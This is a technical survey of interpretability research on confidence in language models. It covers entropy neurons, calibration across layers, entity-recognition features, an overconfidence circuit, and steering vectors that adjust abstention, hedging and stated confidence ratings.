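The feed-forward part of each layer contains thousands of neurons, each of which adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Researchers studying GPT-2 noticed that some neurons in the last layer had very large output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalizes large weights, so useless ones should have shrunk. Wes Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons because activating them changed the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely probability is spread over tokens.

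*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons work. They depend on layer normalization, which rescales the hidden state to a standard size just before the output layer. In GPT-2 Small, the output layer turns the hidden state's 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in that 768-dimensional space have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Their output barely affects the logits directly, but it makes the hidden state longer, so normalization shrinks the whole vector more, including the parts that determine the logits.

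As an invented example, suppose the hidden state is (8, 4, 1, 0), and the output layer uses the first three numbers to score three tokens but ignores the fourth. The vector's length is √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9. If normalization divides by the length and the output layer multiplies by 4.5, the logits are 4, 2 and 0.5. Now suppose an entropy neuron adds 12 to the fourth number.

| | Hidden state | Length | Logits | Probabilities |
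|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | (8, 4, 1, 0) | 9 | 4, 2, 0.5 | 0.86, 0.12, 0.03 |
| Neuron active | (8, 4, 1, 12) | 15 | 2.4, 1.2, 0.3 | 0.70, 0.21, 0.09 |

The first token still leads, but with less confidence. The neuron has done the same thing as temperature scaling with T = 15/9, or about 1.67. The difference is that a practitioner picks one temperature for all inputs, whereas the neuron's activation varies from token to token. (Standard layer normalization also subtracts the vector's mean, which the example leaves out. Llama models leave it out too.)

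To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron's activation at its average and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated this while holding the normalization's divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. They found similar neurons in four other model families, including Llama 2 7B.

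*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating three of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without layer normalization, ablating them had almost no effect on the loss, as the explanation predicts.

The most detailed example is neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. It slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages, each repeated once. During the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking back at the first, so its confidence rises sharply. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. Part of the neuron's activation comes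 from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Disabling three of these heads brought the neuron's activation almost back to its level in the first copy.

The same paper describes token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions move toward the token frequencies in its training data, and these neurons control how close they get. One such neuron in Pythia 410M lowers confidence by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. It has this effect because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency would justify.

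Entropy neurons explain only part of a model's confidence. Chat models often differ in confidence from their base models, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties, so these neurons can't account for the difference. They also affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, ablating entropy neurons has a larger effect on which of the two the model uses than ablating random neurons does. These findings all concern the next-token distribution, which also reflects uncertainty about wording.

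### Late layers that correct confidence

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) used the logit lens to read an answer from each layer and computed the accuracy and ECE of these answers, mainly on MMLU. In Microsoft's Phi-2, accuracy stayed near 25%, the level of guessing among four options, until about layer 22, and leveled off around layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call these last layers a confidence correction phase.

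The researchers found the same pattern on MMLU in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. On four other datasets, accuracy kept improving through the late layers, so they couldn't separate gains in calibration from gains in accuracy. Some of the apparent overconfidence at layer 28 may come from applying the output layer to a vector that later layers would still have changed before the model answered.

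Joshi and colleagues then tried to extract the correction as a single direction. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the residual stream, scaled each change to length 1, and averaged them:

c = (1/3) Σ (A(i) − A(i−1)) / ‖A(i) − A(i−1)‖, for i = 29, 30, 31

Here A(i) is the residual stream after layer i. Adding a small multiple of c to Phi-2's hidden states reduced ECE and maximum calibration error (the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin) without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from humanities questions also helped on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA.

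The method did not work consistently in the other three models, possibly because its formula has no term for confidence. It averages whatever the last three layers add, which in some models may be mostly unrelated to confidence.

They also looked for a link to entropy neurons. The calibration direction does not lie mainly in the directions to which the output layer responds only weakly. When they deleted the smallest 5% to 15% of the output layer's singular values, which removes that weak response, ECE fluctuated only slightly. However, entropy neurons would still work after this deletion, because their output would still lengthen the hidden state and normalization would still shrink the logits. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether entropy neurons contribute to the correction.

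### Features that respond to familiar names

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ a(j) d(j)

Each d(j) is a fixed direction called a feature, a(j) is that feature's activation, and b is a constant vector. Training penalizes the number of nonzero activations, so only a few features are active at once. People can often interpret these features.

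In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study how Gemma 2 models recognize names. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

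They then asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names in each category. Adding the unknown-name feature to its hidden states made it decline almost every time. When they edited the weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction, it declined much less often. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The autoencoders came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions, so chat training probably reused an existing mechanism. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B, and they required large interventions, about twice the length of the hidden state.

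The features also affect recall. Certain attention heads move facts about a name to the position where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even a famous one, and adding the known-name feature made them attend more.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which ones led to particular replies. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it could find no record of him. Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user had activated a group of "can't answer" features, which drove this reply. This suggests that Claude declines to answer by default. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features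 for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball".

Changing the features had roughly the expected effects. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and the other interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. They present their examples as success cases and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

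The same mechanism can explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group even though Claude didn't have the answer. When the researchers strongly inhibited the known-answer features, Claude declined to answer.

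In both papers, these features respond to the question before the model writes an answer. They mostly track whether a name is familiar, much as some probes track whether a question is hard. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that separate questions the model will get right from ones it will get wrong. The best one in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on statements about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

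### A circuit for inflated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied the confidence ratings that models give when asked. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from three datasets, then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. Both models often gave high ratings to wrong answers.

To trace what produces a high rating, the researchers needed a measure that changes smoothly with the network's activations. They compared the logits of two sets of numbers:

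D = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

They used the logit of each number's first token. A large D means the model favors high ratings. Damage that lowers all the logits equally does not change D, so it is not mistaken for a drop in confidence.

Next, they ran the rating step on two conversations that differed only in the answer. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had said "architect". In the second conversation, the researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", as if the model had said it. On one dataset, PopQA, the changes in D correlated with the changes in the stated ratings, with coefficients of 0.82 and 0.73.

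Inserting the truth sometimes raised D, sometimes barely changed it, and sometimes lowered it sharply. To find the circuit for inflated confidence, Zhao and colleagues used only the questions where D fell sharply. On these questions, the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one.

They represented the network as a graph. An edge links one component to a later one that takes in its output through the residual stream. Qwen has 527,743 such edges, and patching each one separately would take far too long. Edge attribution estimates the effects instead:

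edge score ≈ (clean output − corrupted output) × gradient of D

The clean output comes from the conversation with the model's own answer, and the corrupted output comes from the conversation with the substitute answer. The gradient is the rate at which D changes with the receiving component's input. If an output differs by 2 units between the conversations and each unit adds 1.5 to D, the edge scores 3. The researchers averaged the gradient over five steps between the two conversations, because it can be close to zero at one point even when a larger change in the input would change D.

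Since the scores are estimates, the researchers tested the circuit directly. They kept the 3,000 highest-scoring edges, less than 0.6% of the total, and replaced the others with their corrupted values. Circuits of about this size reproduced at least 70% of the difference in D between the two conversations, and larger circuits reproduced over 85%. Removing only the top 3,000 edges reduced D by 74% to 79%. For Qwen on PopQA, D fell by 7.92 from 10.05.

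Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and each model used largely the same ones across datasets. Several early layers in Llama had high attribution scores, but ablating them one at a time had no effect on D, a good reason to check attribution with interventions. The components also overlap in what they do. In Qwen, the separate effects of ablating the top ten add up to about 20.3, but ablating all ten together lowered D by only 8.5. (Intervening on these ten components during the rating step also lowered ECE.)

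Zhao and colleagues tested whether the circuit is a faulty detector of whether an answer is true by repeating the analysis on Qwen with other substitutes for its original answer.

| Substitute answer | Example | Average change in D | Top-ten components in common with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| The correct answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
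| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered D almost as much as the correct one, through the same ten components. The circuit therefore gives high ratings to the answer the model originally chose and lower ratings to almost anything else, whether true or false.

This conclusion applies only to the questions that Zhao and colleagues selected. They picked cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, which guaranteed a large drop in the first row but not the drops in the other rows. For questions where the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first. Those components might respond to truth, but they did not run the same test with wrong answers on them.

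### Is confidence part of recall?

Three papers seem to disagree about how a model's confidence relates to the way it produces answers.

| Study | What it measures | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Teplica and colleagues | A probe's prediction, before the model answers, of how often it will be right | Depends on largely the same components as factual recall |
| Zhao and colleagues | The model's preference for high ratings after certain wrong answers | Depends on mostly different components from factual recall |
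| Kumaran and colleagues | The rating a model gives its own answers, right or wrong | The model stores it right after the answer and retrieves it later |

Teplica and colleagues studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question to predict the fraction of answers that were correct. In one experiment, they blanked out the subject of a question and restored the hidden state at one location at a time. If recall and uncertainty use the same components, each restoration should recover the correct answer's probability and the probe's output by the same fraction. For most questions, this rule explained over 60% of the variation in the answer's probability.

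They also set individual attention and feed-forward components to zero. The resulting change in the probe's output predicted the change in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, although it typically explained only about a third of the variation. Some overlap is almost inevitable because the probe uses the same final hidden state that produces the start of the answer, so anything that disrupts recall is likely to disrupt the probe too.

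Zhao and colleagues used the same questions and method to trace two circuits in Qwen, one for the confidence rating and one for the answer itself. The two circuits shared only three of their top ten components. The answer circuit also extended through earlier layers, while the confidence circuit was concentrated near the output.

These two findings are compatible because Teplica and colleagues measured a correctness signal, while Zhao and colleagues measured verbalized confidence. A model could encode information about its likely accuracy in the components it uses for recall, but produce its confidence rating with other components that make little use of that information.

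Kumaran and colleagues studied when the model works out its confidence rating. It could do so only when asked, by attending to the earlier question and answer, or it could assess the answer automatically and store the result. They focused on the newline right after the answer. A transformer can't attend to later tokens, and the request for a rating comes later in the prompt, so nothing computed at the newline can depend on that request.

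Several experiments suggested that Gemma stores a confidence assessment at the newline. Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence direction there raised or lowered its rating accordingly, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, where the rating begins, worked best in layers 30 to 35. When the researchers copied the newline's hidden state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the rating fell, even though the question and answer had not changed. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect, which suggests that the copied state contained an assessment and not just the content of another answer.

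The researchers then blocked attention between particular positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. Blocking it from the colon to the newline changed about 21%. Blocking it from the newline to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the newline, and from there to the rating.

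The 21% result came from a deliberately short prompt. With a longer prompt, blocking attention to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information could also pass through the more than 100 tokens in between. Even with the short prompt, most ratings did not change. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main mechanism but not the only one. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In Magistral, replacing the newline's hidden state with an average did not clearly disrupt the rating. They attribute this to backup copies of the information in the model's written reasoning.

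This account fits fairly well with the overconfidence circuit. Zhao and colleagues traced the components that act where the rating begins, and Kumaran and colleagues traced where the information comes from. But the two groups interpret the result differently. Kumaran and colleagues describe the stored state as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which goes beyond the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%.

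The additional information did not make the ratings better at identifying mistakes. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The newline may therefore store an assessment that is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. Lu's probes similarly often detected whether a model endorsed an answer rather than whether the answer was correct.

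Researchers would need to intervene on one model and measure both the correctness signal and verbalized confidence to settle whether they come from the same components. Teplica and colleagues suggest applying their analysis to verbalized confidence. If the components are separate, an edit could lower a model's stated confidence without making that confidence any more sensitive to the model's mistakes.

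## Changing confidence while the model runs

Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it runs. It needs no retraining, and its effect ends as soon as the vector is no longer added. A suitable vector makes the model decline more questions, hedge its answers or give lower confidence ratings. These changes improve calibration only if confidence falls mainly for answers that are likely to be wrong, so adding the same vector for every question is rarely enough.

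### The steering recipe

To make a steering vector, researchers collect one group of examples on which the model is confident and another on which it is not. They save the hidden state at a chosen layer and position for each example, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then rescale this difference-in-means direction to a fraction r of the typical length n of a hidden state at that layer, and add some multiple a of it while the model runs:

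v = r n (μ_high − μ_low) / ‖μ_high − μ_low‖

h' = h + a v

As an invented example with three-number hidden states, suppose the high-confidence average is (53, 80, 30) and the low-confidence average is (50, 80, 34). The difference is (3, 0, −4), which has length 5. The hidden states have a length of about 100, so with r = 3% the vector shrinks to length 3 and becomes (1.8, 0, −2.4). Setting a = 2 adds (3.6, 0, −4.8) to each hidden state and raises confidence, and a = −2 subtracts the same amount and lowers it. (Adding one fixed vector to every input has the same effect as changing a constant in the network's weights.)

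The rescaling matters because hidden states differ greatly in size between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance of each number in a middle layer was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a vector that overwhelmed Llama would have no noticeable effect on Gemma.

Researchers choose the layer, position and strength by trying several on held-out questions. The position can matter a lot. Kumaran and colleagues could steer Gemma's confidence ratings at the newline after the answer, but not one token later. Zhao and colleagues steered against the overconfidence direction in two models on three datasets. As they increased the strength, ECE and the Brier score improved at first, but in most cases they leveled off or got worse beyond a moderate strength.

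A good experiment also includes a random vector as a control. Any large enough disturbance can lower a model's confidence, so the chosen direction has to change confidence more than a random one that disturbs the model equally.

### Steering the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether steering changes what a model does as well as what it says about itself. They turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four answers and added a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

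To build the vector for Gemma 3 27B, the researchers ranked questions by the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They took 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of which the model had answered correctly, so correctness could not explain the difference between the groups. They also balanced how often each option number appeared. They scaled the vector to 3% of the hidden-state length, multiplied it by factors from -2 to 2, and added it while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

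Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The table shows the results at the two extremes, averaged over layers 30 to 40. (The shares of right and wrong answers follow from the abstention rate and the accuracy.)

| | Strongest push toward low confidence | Strongest push toward high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Answered correctly | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Answered incorrectly | 13.7% | 43.1% |
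| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |

The vector clearly controls how often Gemma answers, but it did much less to improve Gemma's choice of which questions to answer. About half of the additional answers Gemma gave at the high-confidence extreme were right, compared with 59% of the answers it gave when it was most cautious. If a wrong answer loses one point, the two extremes score almost the same, 6.1 and 6.8 points per 100 questions. Gemma's confidence was a weak predictor of correctness to begin with (AUROC 0.62), and a probe at the position where the researchers added the vector reached only 0.59.

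Steering could affect abstention by two routes. It might change the model's confidence in the answers, or it might change the rule by which the model decides, so that it abstains at a confidence where it would previously have answered. Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these routes with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity. They measured the first route by the shift in confidence:

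M1 = change in the best answer's probability − change in the probability of abstaining

For the second route, they fitted one curve that predicts abstention from the best answer's probability without steering, and another with steering. M2 is the gap between the two curves at the same probability. The effect through each route is the product of two regression coefficients, one for how far steering moves the intermediate quantity and one for how far that quantity moves the log-odds of abstaining. The first route accounted for −0.55 of a total effect of −0.82, or 67.1%, and the second for −0.22, or 26.2%. (The parts need not add up exactly because the model of abstention is nonlinear.)

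The 67.1% is less informative than it looks, because M1 includes the probability of abstaining. Without steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 0.37, and abstaining had 0.25. Gemma always gives the most likely option, so if steering changed these to 0.30 and 0.40, it would abstain. A vector that only made the token "5" more likely would therefore also produce a large shift in M1. The steering vector could partly be doing this, since the researchers built it from a margin that includes the same probability.

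Other experiments in the paper avoid this problem by measuring confidence before the model has the option to abstain. When this earlier confidence was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain later. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty or wording of the question did, and the other three models gave similar results. These correlations support the idea that abstention depends on confidence. The steering experiment shows that intervening inside the network can change abstention, but the evidence that the vector does this by changing confidence is weaker.

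An instruction can also change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. But it was much too cautious, abstaining half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. The same instruction had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers therefore wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the most effective.

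### Steering the wording

A model can express doubt without giving a number or refusing to answer. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty from the listener's side:

verbal uncertainty = 1 − probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer

Verbal uncertainty is how uncertain an answer sounds. If someone asks for the 29th largest city in England, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". Another language model scored the verbal uncertainty of each answer.

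Ji and colleagues averaged the hidden states for questions that drew the most hedged answers, and subtracted the average for those that drew the least hedged ones. They call the resulting direction the verbal uncertainty feature. Directions from three trivia datasets were very similar from the middle layers onward, and adding the feature made answers sound less certain in all the models they tested. (*U-Space* also reports, in a 2026 study, that adding an ambiguity direction lowered a model's confidence in the targeted stretch of its reasoning.)

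How uncertain the models sounded was only loosely related to how much their answers varied, which Ji and colleagues measured with semantic entropy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google) and 0.05 on PopQA. The model often gave different answers to the same question but sounded sure of each one.

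To bring the two closer together, they set the steering strength separately for each question:

a = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, but never below 0 or above a fixed maximum

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. A question with semantic uncertainty of 0.8 and verbal uncertainty of 0.1 gets a steering strength of 0.7, unless the maximum is lower. A question with values of 0.2 and 0.5, respectively, gets no steering, so the method can only add doubt. The table gives averages over the three datasets, before and after steering.

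| Model | Confident wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident wrong answers fell by a relative 30% or so on average, while right answers fell by one or two percentage points. Much of the improvement came from refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points and wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7, so only 3.4 points came from answers that stayed wrong but became hedged. The method added doubt mainly to wrong answers, whose average verbal uncertainty in that model rose from 0.49 to 0.61, while that of right answers rose only from 0.17 to 0.20.

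Random vectors also produce part of this effect. On TriviaQA, they reduced Llama's confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the verbal uncertainty feature reduced them to 19.0%. The feature had a larger advantage on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the feature.

These results also required sampling several answers to each question. When Ji and colleagues replaced the sampling with probes that predict both kinds of uncertainty, the rate on NQ-Open was 28.5%, nearly as good as with sampling. On TriviaQA and PopQA it was 22.3% and 29.7%, slightly worse than the random vectors had achieved with sampling. Steering without sampling therefore depends heavily on how good the probes are.

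### Matching stated confidence to the correctness signal

Ji and colleagues matched a model's wording to how much its answers varied, but answers can vary little even when they are wrong. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) instead matched stated confidence to the correctness signal, working mainly with the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

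They first trained two linear probes, one to predict how often the model solves a problem, measured over 50 attempts, and the other to predict the confidence the model states. Both worked well on new questions. They computed the cosine between the probes' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the probes' directions overlap little more than random ones would.

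Miao and Ungar got the same result in a broader comparison. After they removed ten directions that predict accuracy from the hidden states, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power (its R²). But the angle between the accuracy and confidence directions depends on the method and the prompt. Difference-in-means directions had a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. In the second case, steering toward higher stated confidence also made the solutions less accurate.

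Since the two signals lie in different directions, Miao and Ungar read one and pushed along the other. To find the direction to push along, they asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 different instructions, ranging from very cautious to none at all. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences across questions. Subtracting within each question cancels out its topic and difficulty, but the vector may still contain some trace of the instruction to be cautious.

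The method then has two stages:

1. A probe reads the hidden state at the end of the problem and predicts the model's chance of solving it. Isotonic regression on held-out problems corrects this prediction, which becomes the target c.
2. A curve f, also measured on held-out problems, gives the average rating the model states at each steering strength. The method reads this curve backward to find the strength that should produce the target: a = f⁻¹(c).

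On MATH, a set of competition problems, Mistral's average rating was 64.7% without steering, 51.4% at a steering strength of −0.50 and 23.1% at −0.75. If the probe predicts a 40% chance of success, a straight line between the last two points gives a strength of about −0.60. Miao and Ungar fit a smooth curve instead. A predicted chance of 90% would give a positive strength.

The table shows ECE on MATH, in percentage points. SteerConf uses only prompts, combining the ratings a model gives under cautious and confident instructions.

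| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

These figures compare the average of 50 ratings for each problem with the share of correct answers among 50 separately generated solutions. A user normally sees one rating, and every rating can be misleading even when the average is perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that solves a problem 40% of the time could put its confidence at 0% in 30 of its ratings and 100% in the other 20. Averaging also makes the Brier scores look unusually good. Mistral's fell to 0.021, but on a problem that a model solves half the time, even the ideal forecast of 50% would score 0.25 against individual solutions.

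The rating also comes from a separate prompt that tells the model not to solve the problem. Like a probe applied to the prompt alone, the rating can only reflect how hard the problem is for the model.

### Why not just print the probe's number?

The first stage of this method produces a calibrated probability, and the second steers the model to repeat it. If everything works perfectly, the average rating is f(f⁻¹(c)), which equals c. The steered rating therefore adds no information about correctness to the probe's number, and any error in the curve makes the rating worse. Displaying the probe's number would also avoid the extra generation. Miao and Ungar compare steering with the model's own ratings, its token probabilities and SteerConf, but not with the probe's number, so the drop from 35.1 to 3.3 does not show that steering is better than displaying that number.

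The best reply is that printing a number changes neither the model's wording nor its decisions, such as whether to answer. If steering changes the signal that wording and decisions both depend on, they should change together. The abstention experiment supports part of this reply, since one vector moved Gemma's abstention rate by almost 60 percentage points. The closest match is the work of Ji and colleagues, who varied the steering strength by question and changed both wording and refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between verbal and semantic uncertainty rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

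The reply doesn't apply to the two-stage method as Miao and Ungar built it. They steer only the separate rating prompt to avoid disturbing the solution, so the model's answer and its wording don't change.

A developer can also base decisions on a probe without changing the hidden states. A few lines of code can replace an answer with "I don't know" when the probe's confidence estimate falls below 75%. More elaborate rules are possible for software agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) describes systems that make an agent reconsider a step when its confidence is low, or hand the step to a stronger model. It also reports that uncertainty helps identify attempts that are going to fail but imperfectly predicts whether a correction will help, which would also be a problem for steering.

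Wording is harder to control from outside the model. If a long answer contains nine solid claims and one doubtful one, a single confidence number cannot show the reader which claim to check, but steering could in principle make the model hedge only the doubtful one. Ji and colleagues tested answers about a sentence long, so there is little evidence yet on long answers, where steering would have the clearest advantage. A fair test would also compare steering with the simpler method of putting the probe's number in the prompt and letting the model choose its words accordingly.

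### Acting only on suspect answers

Lowering a model's confidence in all its answers corrects overconfidence on average, but it also makes the model less confident in its correct answers. In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to intervene only when the model is confident and probably wrong. They asked Qwen3-4B to solve math problems and then fill in a field marked "is_confident" with "yes" or "no". It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

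Their method works on the short stretch of fixed text between the answer and the "yes" or "no", so it can't change the answer. A probe at layer 18 estimates the probability p that a "yes" would be wrong. If p is at least 0.5, the method rescales the output z of each attention head in the next four layers:

z' = (1 + (g − 1) p) z

If the probe score p is below 0.5, the head outputs don't change. Each head has its own learned number g. For a head with g = 0.2, a probe score of 0.9 multiplies the output by 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Training set the values of g to push wrong "yes" responses toward "no" while keeping at least 70% of the original preference for "yes" on right answers. It also penalized values far from 1, so that most heads would stay nearly unchanged.

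Li and colleagues tried this at the last token before the "yes" or "no", and also at the five tokens before that one.

| Model and intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" | Right "yes" changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 21.9% | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
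| Gemma 3 4B, none | 26.3% | 0.768 | | |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, five earlier tokens | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The rise in Qwen's AUROC comes from the probe's information, since post-hoc calibration of the original score could not have separated the answers this well. But the earlier objection applies here too, because replacing "yes" with "no" whenever p exceeds 0.5 would also use that information without changing any attention head. Li and colleagues do not report how well this would work.

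They compared their method with ordinary steering, which changed only 0.1% of Qwen's wrong "yes" responses and 0.5% of Gemma's. This may have been a weak baseline. They multiplied a normalized vector by factors of 1 to 8, and if the hidden states were hundreds of units long, as they are in some models, the added vector was very small by comparison.

Sadeghi and Becker looked more closely at which errors steering can turn into abstentions. They gave three models 4,000 questions from PopQA and sampled five more answers to each. Among questions where none of the answers was correct, they called an error uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeated the original wrong answer, and confident if at least four did. They then steered the models toward "unknown" on every question, using the difference between questions the model could and could not answer correctly. To compare directions fairly,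 they adjusted the strength of each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The table shows the rise in abstentions, in percentage points.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Uncertain errors, random direction | Confident errors | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

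Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions but hardly affected confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead people. Li and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they count an answer as confident when the model writes "yes" after it. Qwen3-4B did so after nearly every answer, so its wrong "yes" responses probably include many answers that it would not have repeated.

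Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that a probe flagged. They decided in advance that this had to keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and cause at most half as many unnecessary abstentions, on questions the model had answered correctly, as steering every question. It passed only in Qwen, where it kept 84% of the gain and added 0.8 points of unnecessary abstentions instead of 3. In Llama, it kept only 65% of the gain. Flagging questions by the entropy of the first answer token, which needs no access to hidden states, passed in Llama and failed in the other two models.

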